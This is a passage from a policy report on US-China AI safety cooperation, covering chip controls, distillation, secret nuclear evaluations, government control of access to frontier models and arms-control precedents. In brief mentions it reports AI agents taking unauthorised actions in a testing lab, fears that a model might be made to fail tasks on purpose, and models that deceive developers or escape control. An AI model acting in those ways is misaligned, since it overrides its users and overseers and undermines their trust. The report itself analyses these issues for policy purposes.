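A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country over the internet. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according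 to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The Commerce Department attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department thus helped write the restriction while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with the government that the rule restricts. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, but each new restriction makes it harder for a Chinese official to argue at home that sharing information with the Americans is safe.

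Chip controls that require data centres to identify their users can help safety cooperation, because they will produce records of who is training large models and where. Inspectors would need those records under any future agreement to limit training. At present the records serve only American enforcement, and Beijing would want the same information about American data centres.

### Distillation

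On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training other models on their outputs. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

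The published evidence of unauthorized distillation comes mostly from companies that say they are victims of it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders cannot confirm who was behind the accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much another model gained from training on Claude's answers. Companies commonly use distillation on their own models, and the dispute is about using it on another company's model without permission.

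Distillation is a safety issue as well as a commercial one, since a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Both governments could therefore, in principle, want to discuss it. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the talks might take it up once there was more trust. For now, distillation gives American companies a reason to keep Chinese users out. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access from China, so safety researchers there cannot readily test their models, although American researchers can freely download and examine Chinese open-weight models. The accusation may also make American companies' lawyers more nervous about the next edition of the Singapore research agenda, to which employees of Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI all contributed.

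### The two governments' cases

American officials argue that their country's lead in AI is itself a safeguard. Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, and sees no conflict between staying ahead and agreeing to keep humans in charge of military operations. The Commerce Department says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, but not for uses that threaten American security. On this view, selling China better chips would strengthen the rival whose models worry Washington most, and distillation lets that rival avoid the cost of research. Trump says regulation could let China overtake the United States. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again opposed global rules for AI.

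Former American officials give a further reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and reveals vulnerabilities that the United States might exploit. This argument could help persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

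The Chinese government says that AI's dangers concern everyone and that every country has the right to develop the technology. It accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials say they take safety seriously, but they object to measures that would stop China catching up, and safety proposals that come with chip controls look to them like containment. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower development and continued chip controls, China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

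The two governments disagree about who benefits from an American lead. In the race models described earlier, a leader with a large margin can take more care, which supports Washington's case if American companies would use the margin to improve safety. Beijing has no assurance that they would. A limit that froze both countries at their current levels would also leave China permanently second, so China is more likely to accept measures that do not affect the ranking, such as incident notices.

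### Researchers still write papers together

Scientists in the two countries have worked together on AI for much longer than their governments have discussed it. Bucknall and colleagues, whose 2025 paper uses the two countries as a case study, note that joint AI research is common even between geopolitical rivals. The usual measure is the number of co-authored papers, meaning those whose authors list institutions in both countries. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of such papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and was about two and a half times the number for the next most productive pair, Britain and China. But the number of US-China papers grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the slowest rate of the period.

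A more recent count, in Will Knight's Wired article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (2026), covers NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Of the 5,290 papers from the 2025 conference, 141 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Joint work continued despite political pressure, but it grew more slowly than the field. Neither count separates safety research from other AI research. Papers also take months or years to appear, so the 2025 figures partly reflect decisions that researchers made before the latest restrictions.

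### Lists, visas and funding rules

Most American restrictions on scientists forbid certain transfers, payments or trips rather than all work with Chinese colleagues. Universities are left to decide what else is too risky.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it normally leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending controlled goods, software or technology to listed organisations | Conversation, published research |
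| Blocking sanctions | Almost any dealing with the people and bodies named, including services | Little without a licence or exemption |
| "Deemed export" rule | Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States | Published work and basic research meant for publication |
| 2020 visa proclamation | Entry of graduate students and researchers linked to China's programme for military use of civilian technology | Undergraduates, permanent residents |
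| Research-security law | Federal money for members of "malign" foreign talent programmes | Ordinary joint papers and conferences |

The deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States, even in a laboratory conversation, as an export to that person's country. A Chinese doctoral student in California needs no licence to study how a published model deceives its users, because the model and the resulting paper are both open. A chip company would need a licence before giving the same student controlled, unpublished design details for the project. Most safety research is open and therefore exempt, but the exemption helps least where the work needs a company's unreleased models or a government's weapons knowledge.

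In early 2025 the Commerce Department added two Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Both had been unusually active in international work on AI safety. In January it listed Zhipu AI, which had signed the companies' safety commitments in Seoul the previous May. In March it listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists on AI's worst dangers. American researchers are still allowed to talk to both, but the listings showed other Chinese organisations that taking part in safety work would not protect them, and gave American universities a reason to refuse invitations.

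The lists are easy to confuse, as happened at the NeurIPS conference in March 2026. The organisers published rules that barred institutions under American sanctions from services such as peer review, but linked to a government search tool that also covers the Entity List. This wider ban, which the law did not require, would have excluded researchers at Huawei and several leading Chinese universities. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed scientific body, responded by withdrawing funding for travel to the conference. Within days, after the threat of a boycott, the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, and limited the rule to people and bodies under blocking sanctions.

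Visa policy has also been unpredictable. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A student choosing a five-year doctoral programme has to plan for either policy. Partly because of visa problems, NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City for its 2025 conference, which helped people who could not enter the United States but separated them from many of the people they wanted to meet.

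The US government has also narrowed the joint research with China that it supports. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The following month the University of Michigan ended a 20-year partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after pressure from the chairman of a House committee on China. In 2025 the House passed a provision that would have denied federal research money to scientists with recent ties to certain Chinese institutions. Congress left it out of the final defence bill, but a young researcher who needs grants may still avoid a Chinese co-author in case Congress revives the provision.

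*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of this caution. It surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had considered leaving. The survey covered all sciences, and it took place around the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that had prosecuted several academics, so the level of fear may differ now. Still, it shows that rules aimed at a few people can affect many more.

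China also restricts its AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading ones to avoid travelling to the United States, because they might reveal secrets or face arrest. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had turned down an invitation to that month's summit in Paris. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. An anti-espionage law that China widened in 2023 covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase vague enough to make a Chinese scientist hesitate to send test results abroad. Chinese officials usually give such instructions privately, so measuring their effect is much harder than counting the names on an American list.

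### Unofficial dialogues

Some scientists and former officials meet without representing their governments, so they can discuss subjects that diplomats avoid. The best-known series of such meetings on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China.

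The statements from these meetings have become more detailed. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines": AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on models that deceive or escape control.

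Governments have adopted the milder parts of this programme, but none has accepted the red lines as binding. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul promised to develop thresholds for severe risk, which resemble red lines, but governments dropped the subject at the next summit. In April 2025, seven months after the Venice statement, Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI at a Politburo session. The incident channel of September 2026 is a modest version of joint emergency planning. It is unclear whether the scientists caused any of these steps, since officials had other advisers and, by 2026, real incidents to worry about.

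Security experts seem to be closer to the officials. The unofficial US-China group that warned about nuclear command networks published three proposals in mid-September 2026, days before Bessent's meeting in New York. It wanted a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems, human control over major cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The group's work helps inform official discussions, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Within ten days the two governments had agreed to the hotline in principle. Bessent's account of Shenzhen partly matches the proposal on cyberattacks, if a major cyberattack counts as a major military operation. Neither government has publicly taken up the nuclear ban, which would restrict what their militaries and intelligence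 agencies can do to each other.

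## How secrecy limits the sharing of test data, models and results

Secrecy can stop scientists from sharing what they know even when they are free to meet. This matters most when they test whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, because a good test contains sensitive knowledge. Governments keep such tests secret to stop that knowledge from spreading, and companies guard unreleased models against competitors and thieves. As a result, very few people can check findings that many others rely on.

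### Why nuclear knowledge is secret from the start

Most American government secrets become secret when an authorised official decides that releasing them would damage national security, but nuclear weapons information is secret without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines "restricted data" as all information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or about producing the material for them, unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and Congress wanted to keep it that way. Physicists elsewhere could rediscover how it worked, so a law that covered only marked government documents would have left much of this knowledge unprotected.

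The definition does not say who must have produced the information, so as written it covers a private citizen's own calculations. Courts have never settled whether it can cover them. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeals court ruled on it. It is also unclear whether the definition can cover a weapon detail that an AI model works out without being given it. Chemical and biological knowledge is not born secret, although governments classify some of it.

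### A weapons test, step by step

To test whether a new model could help a hostile group build a nuclear weapon, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the American arsenal, would write questions with colleagues at the national laboratories. They need security clearances because a question can reveal almost as much as an answer. For example, a reader could learn from a question about preventing a particular fault in a component that designers have that problem. Researchers without clearance therefore cannot judge whether the questions cover the work that bomb-makers struggle with.

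The answers stay on classified computers, so company staff without clearance cannot learn which of their model's answers were right. If they wrote a correct answer key themselves, they might be producing restricted data. Academics often find mistakes in the answer keys of public tests, but nobody outside the agency can check this test's key.

The questions cannot leave the classified computers, so the model has to be brought to them. In April 2024 NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous answers from Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first such test of a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Commercial confidentiality is a further obstacle at this step, because a company has to trust officials with its main asset and can refuse. A university without cleared computers cannot take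 part, even if it has excellent nuclear physicists.

Officials also have reason to restrict the test scores. A breakdown by topic would show someone trying to build a bomb which model to use and which of its answers to believe. Without that breakdown, another company cannot compare its own model, and a foreign institute cannot tell whether the tested model is a concern. Britain is a partial exception because a 1958 defence agreement allows it to exchange nuclear weapons information with the United States. British specialists could in principle repeat an American test, but the Japanese or Kenyan institute has no such agreement.

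The public usually learns very little about the results. For example, Anthropic has published the accuracy of a nuclear filter that came out of this work, but not how well Claude answered NNSA's questions. Even a published score may be hard to interpret if readers don't know how many questions were asked. Suppose testers report that a model answered 60% of their secret questions correctly and its successor answered 70%. If they asked 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the improvement is almost certainly real. If they asked 50, the margin is about 13 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

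This secrecy does the most harm by preventing other scientists from reproducing the results. Scientists normally trust a surprising finding only after another team has repeated the experiment, but here a second team would need the questions, the answers, the model and permission to see all of them. Everyone else has to rely on the reputation of the agency and the company.

### A nuclear filter built without sharing secrets

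In 2025 Anthropic and NNSA worked around part of this problem when they built a classifier, an AI system that sorts content, to identify conversations in which a user may be seeking help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic says the hardest part was that neither side could show the other its evidence, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

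After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic made corrections, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

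In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. This is possible only if about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, whereas in real use almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If there were 300 test conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of labeling all 80 correctly. If that classifier monitored a million harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 harmful ones.

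When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

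The method worked because Anthropic could recognize a dangerous conversation without knowing why the physics in it is dangerous. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. A company that copies the approach still has to trust NNSA's list, and so do academics, who cannot tell whether the list omits an important route to a weapon.

### What the testing agreements make public

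NNSA's work with Anthropic covers one subject, while CAISI, the American institute, has broader agreements with five companies. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The other three are the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

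CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in classified settings. Staff from other agencies may take part, and a task force of government experts on national security regularly comments on the work. The agreements are also meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", so a foreign institute that asks to see the results is asking for information that American officials also use to judge their country's lead.

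In its announcement, NIST did not list the evaluations, give any scores, or promise to publish results. CAISI and its predecessor have published a few evaluations, including a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet conducted jointly with Britain and a report on DeepSeek. The DeepSeek report was probably easier to publish, because CAISI had no duty of confidentiality to that company.

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute its systems at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institutes also received versions never released to the public and internal security information, and their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. This cooperation went much further than either institute's public reports suggest,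 but it depended on the company's continued consent and, as became clear in 2026, on the US government's.

### Which governments could test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave selected organisations a preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers exploited them. Roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, received the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

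| Model and date | Who had access | Who did not | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US government, Britain's institute, selected organisations | EU bodies | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from 12 June | No customers after 13 June | Foreign nationals by order; everyone else by Anthropic's choice | Trump administration, then Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Selected American companies and agencies | Allied governments | Trump administration |
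| Mythos 5, September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, besides American users | | Anthropic, after Washington lifted its June order |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Selected American organisations | Britain's institute, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |

At first Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, although the White House objected to adding more users, saying the company lacked the computing power to serve them (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, 2026). Britain's institute tested the preview and published its assessment. European officials had to rely on such accounts, and The Decoder notes that without technical details, regulators could do little to assess the risk or decide which defences to strengthen first.

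On 12 June the US government took over the decision on access and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with heavier safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the government cited technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, though some early users kept the preview. The EU lost the access that Anthropic had offered it only days before.

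The US government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos to partners abroad. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now dictated which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts can be true if officials make requests that companies feel unable to refuse.

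In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's institute before launch. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had done so with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, the White House asked for American tests to come first, which affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A US official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. Only weeks earlier, Britain's institute had tested another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. If the policy already applied then, the Americans must have finished their own tests of Astra quickly.

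The administration withdrew the request in October, so the British lost early access only for weeks. Even a short gap can matter, because an institute that gets a model after launch can still find faults, but users already have the model by then. The companies also lose one of their most critical testers. In August the institute had reported OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, an American test is not a full substitute for a British one.

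Observers disagreed about what Britain should conclude. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that testing should be compulsory, since an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, expected more such refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British law could bind companies that sell models in Britain, but it would not easily reach models available only to American organisations. If McBride is right, those are likely to include the models that most worry governments.

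Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes does not prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, and weakens the evidence and trust that all sides would need if one occurred. The restrictions also came while Washington was asking Europeans for help. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in late June, while the White House was limiting their access to frontier models.

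### When the safety partner is also a customer

The US government also buys AI models, and what it wants as a customer can conflict with a company's safety rules. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion.

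In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Chatham House says no American company had previously received the label.

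The department does not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out, and it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to fail at tasks the company disliked. A commander who discovers such a failure during an operation cannot simply switch to another product. Anthropic argues that its products could end up in autonomous armed drones or mass surveillance, and that it may decline to sell them for those purposes. It also says the government did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that if the label stands, the defence secretary will have "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

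Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation illegal because the department had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

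On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute has not ended safety work between Anthropic and the government. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, still counted the company as a partner in May. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, use Mythos against foreign adversaries. But the defence department treated Anthropic's ability to make Claude refuse certain tasks as a danger, and the nuclear classifier depends on a similar kind of control. A company that wants government contracts now has a reason to play down how closely it can control its models, which safety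 testers need to know.

A national security directive of 5 June tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts consider it a response to this dispute. A government that relies on a model for its own operations may also be less willing to publish the model's faults, since its adversaries would read about them too.

### How much secrecy the tests need

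The best argument for secrecy is that an agency can release a secret test later but cannot take back a published one. Bucknall and colleagues describe two ways a shared test could help someone build a dangerous model. A rival could use the testers' techniques for drawing out a model's best performance to improve its own model. A builder could also run the test after each adjustment to a model and keep whatever raises the score. Publication can also ruin the test, because once the questions enter a later model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers.

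Another reason to restrict access to models that can hack is that defenders need time to repair weaknesses before attackers learn about them. Limited access to Mythos was supposed to give them that time. This justifies withholding a model from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from an allied government's testers, because that government also has hospitals and banks to defend.

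Critics of secrecy can accept that some test material is too dangerous to publish and still ask for far more openness. The danger lies in the questions, the answers and the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. It is usually safe to disclose the number of questions, the number of attempts, the qualifications of the people who marked the answers, and how well people did on the same questions with only a search engine. If testers withhold these facts too, readers cannot tell a careless test from a careful one. A company could truthfully announce that government experts had found no serious risk, even if those experts had spent only one afternoon with an old version of its model.

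Britain's April assessment of Mythos Preview shows how useful such facts can be. The institute reported that the model was the first to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A reader can work out from the three successes in ten that the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can complete the attack, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so. Outsiders could not have made that distinction if the institute had announced only that Mythos was "capable of autonomous attacks".

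When test questions must stay secret, a second team with security clearance could repeat the test and publish only whether it got the same result. The 1958 agreement gives the United States and Britain a legal basis for trying this with nuclear questions. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure environments in which testers can examine a model without revealing their test data.

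## Which safety research rivals can share without helping each other

Unlike secret test questions about nuclear weapons, most AI safety research contains no state secrets, and American researchers already do some of it with Chinese colleagues. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A government that wants to encourage or restrict such work needs to know which projects might also help a rival build more powerful AI.

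### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which safety cooperation with a rival can go wrong:

- **Advancing dangerous abilities everywhere.** A safety project may produce a technique that makes all models stronger, including in ways nobody wanted.
- **Helping the rival more.** The country that is ahead usually has more to teach than to learn, so even an equal exchange can narrow its lead.
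- **Exposing sensitive information.** To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- **Giving an opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or use computers meant for safety experiments to build something harmful.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances abilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
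|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding model weights. They get the best ratings because they mostly record what all sides already know. The "minimal" rating for sabotage may understate the risk, though. In 2014 NIST removed a random number generator from its cryptographic standards after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it. Bucknall and colleagues worry more about states using standards to favour their own companies.

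**Verification** research studies how to check claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It rarely improves the model, and the parties can agree in advance which facts to check. It also benefits more from joint work than other research does, because neither side will trust a measuring device that its rival designed alone. A dishonest partner could still build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

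**Evaluations** are riskier to share when they involve weapons or hacking, or when they reveal testers' techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk, as does research on why test scores are unreliable.

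**Infrastructure** means shared computers and research software. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a hacking model, although the other partners might notice. Software for running tests is much safer to share. The International Network used two such packages in its first joint exercise, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and considered only the risks of cooperation, leaving the benefits to later research. This matters because a protocol that records what everyone already knows may be safe to share only because sharing it changes little. The risks also vary widely within each area, so a government would do better to judge individual projects.

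### When safety research makes a model more useful

The standard example of a capability externality is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which customers want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. A laboratory that shared the method to make a rival's model safer would also have improved the rival's product.

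Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far safety can be separated from ability. They combined chat models' results on 12 general tests into one ability score, then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order. Two common tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the ability score. General ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference tests were about as closely tied to ability as ability tests were to one another. The researchers also found it hard to predict which safety tests would have low correlations, and they recommend measuring the correlations instead of relying on intuition.

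These correlations do not show which methods are safe to share, because a stronger model may do better on a safety test even if its safety method adds nothing to its strength. To find out what a method contributes, researchers would need to measure the same model's abilities before and after applying it. Removing weapons knowledge from a model, for instance, should leave its general abilities unchanged or slightly worse.

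Even a method that passes this test may help a rival if it lets the rival use its models more widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so progress on them helps innovation as well as safety. That gives companies a good reason to pay for the research, but it weakens the document's claim that sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". A company will sell more agents if it can trust them, and an army will use them for more tasks. Most safety methods help rivals in this way to some degree, but a filter for questions about nerve gas helps much less than a method for making agents reliable.

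### Three precedents from arms control

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for **permissive action links**, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks made Americans safer from an accidental war without making Soviet bombs more powerful. Early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that complex safety technology is harder to share because engineers have to work together closely and each side risks revealing more.

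Some AI safeguards are easier to separate from the model than others. A filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs sits outside the model, so a developer could describe it without discussing how the model works. A model's tendency to refuse requests is part of the same weights as its abilities, so explaining how to produce it may mean explaining how to train a good model. Neither safeguard is much use against someone who has downloaded the weights, since that person can run the model without the filter and retrain it not to refuse.

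The **Joint Verification Experiment** is the best precedent for research on verification. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1974). By 1988 neither had ratified the treaty, because they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. To try their methods together, scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada that August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

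The Americans' preferred method, CORRTEX, estimated an explosion's power from the shock wave it sent through the surrounding rock, so both sides could learn the one number they needed without examining the bomb. President Reagan said in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) that the tests had shown CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with rules that let each country take such measurements at the other's larger tests.

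Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the measurements. The experiment took place while relations were improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, so it does not show that joint research can create political goodwill where there is none.

The United States and China could try a similar experiment with an old model. Scientists from both countries would measure a training run of known size and see whose instruments gave the right answer. Applying the method to real training runs would be harder than for nuclear tests, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground far away, while a training run gives no comparable signal and a developer can split it between several sites. Governments also owned the bombs, whereas companies own most frontier models. The test treaty limited the force of explosions, a measure that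 did not change in the 16 years the treaty took to come into force. A limit on computing power may become outdated much sooner, because developers can find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power.

The **Open Skies Treaty**, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. It limited the resolution of the cameras, and the host country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own. The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2025) explains that members could also ask for copies of others' images, so a country with few aircraft could still benefit. An AI agreement could copy this by fixing in advance what inspectors may measure in a data centre and giving both sides the same readings.

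Technical safeguards can limit what a rival learns from cooperation, but they can't make either government continue with it. The United States left the carefully designed Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, saying that Russia had restricted flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia left a year later. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, says strategic competition has since derailed official work. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

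### Ways to share less

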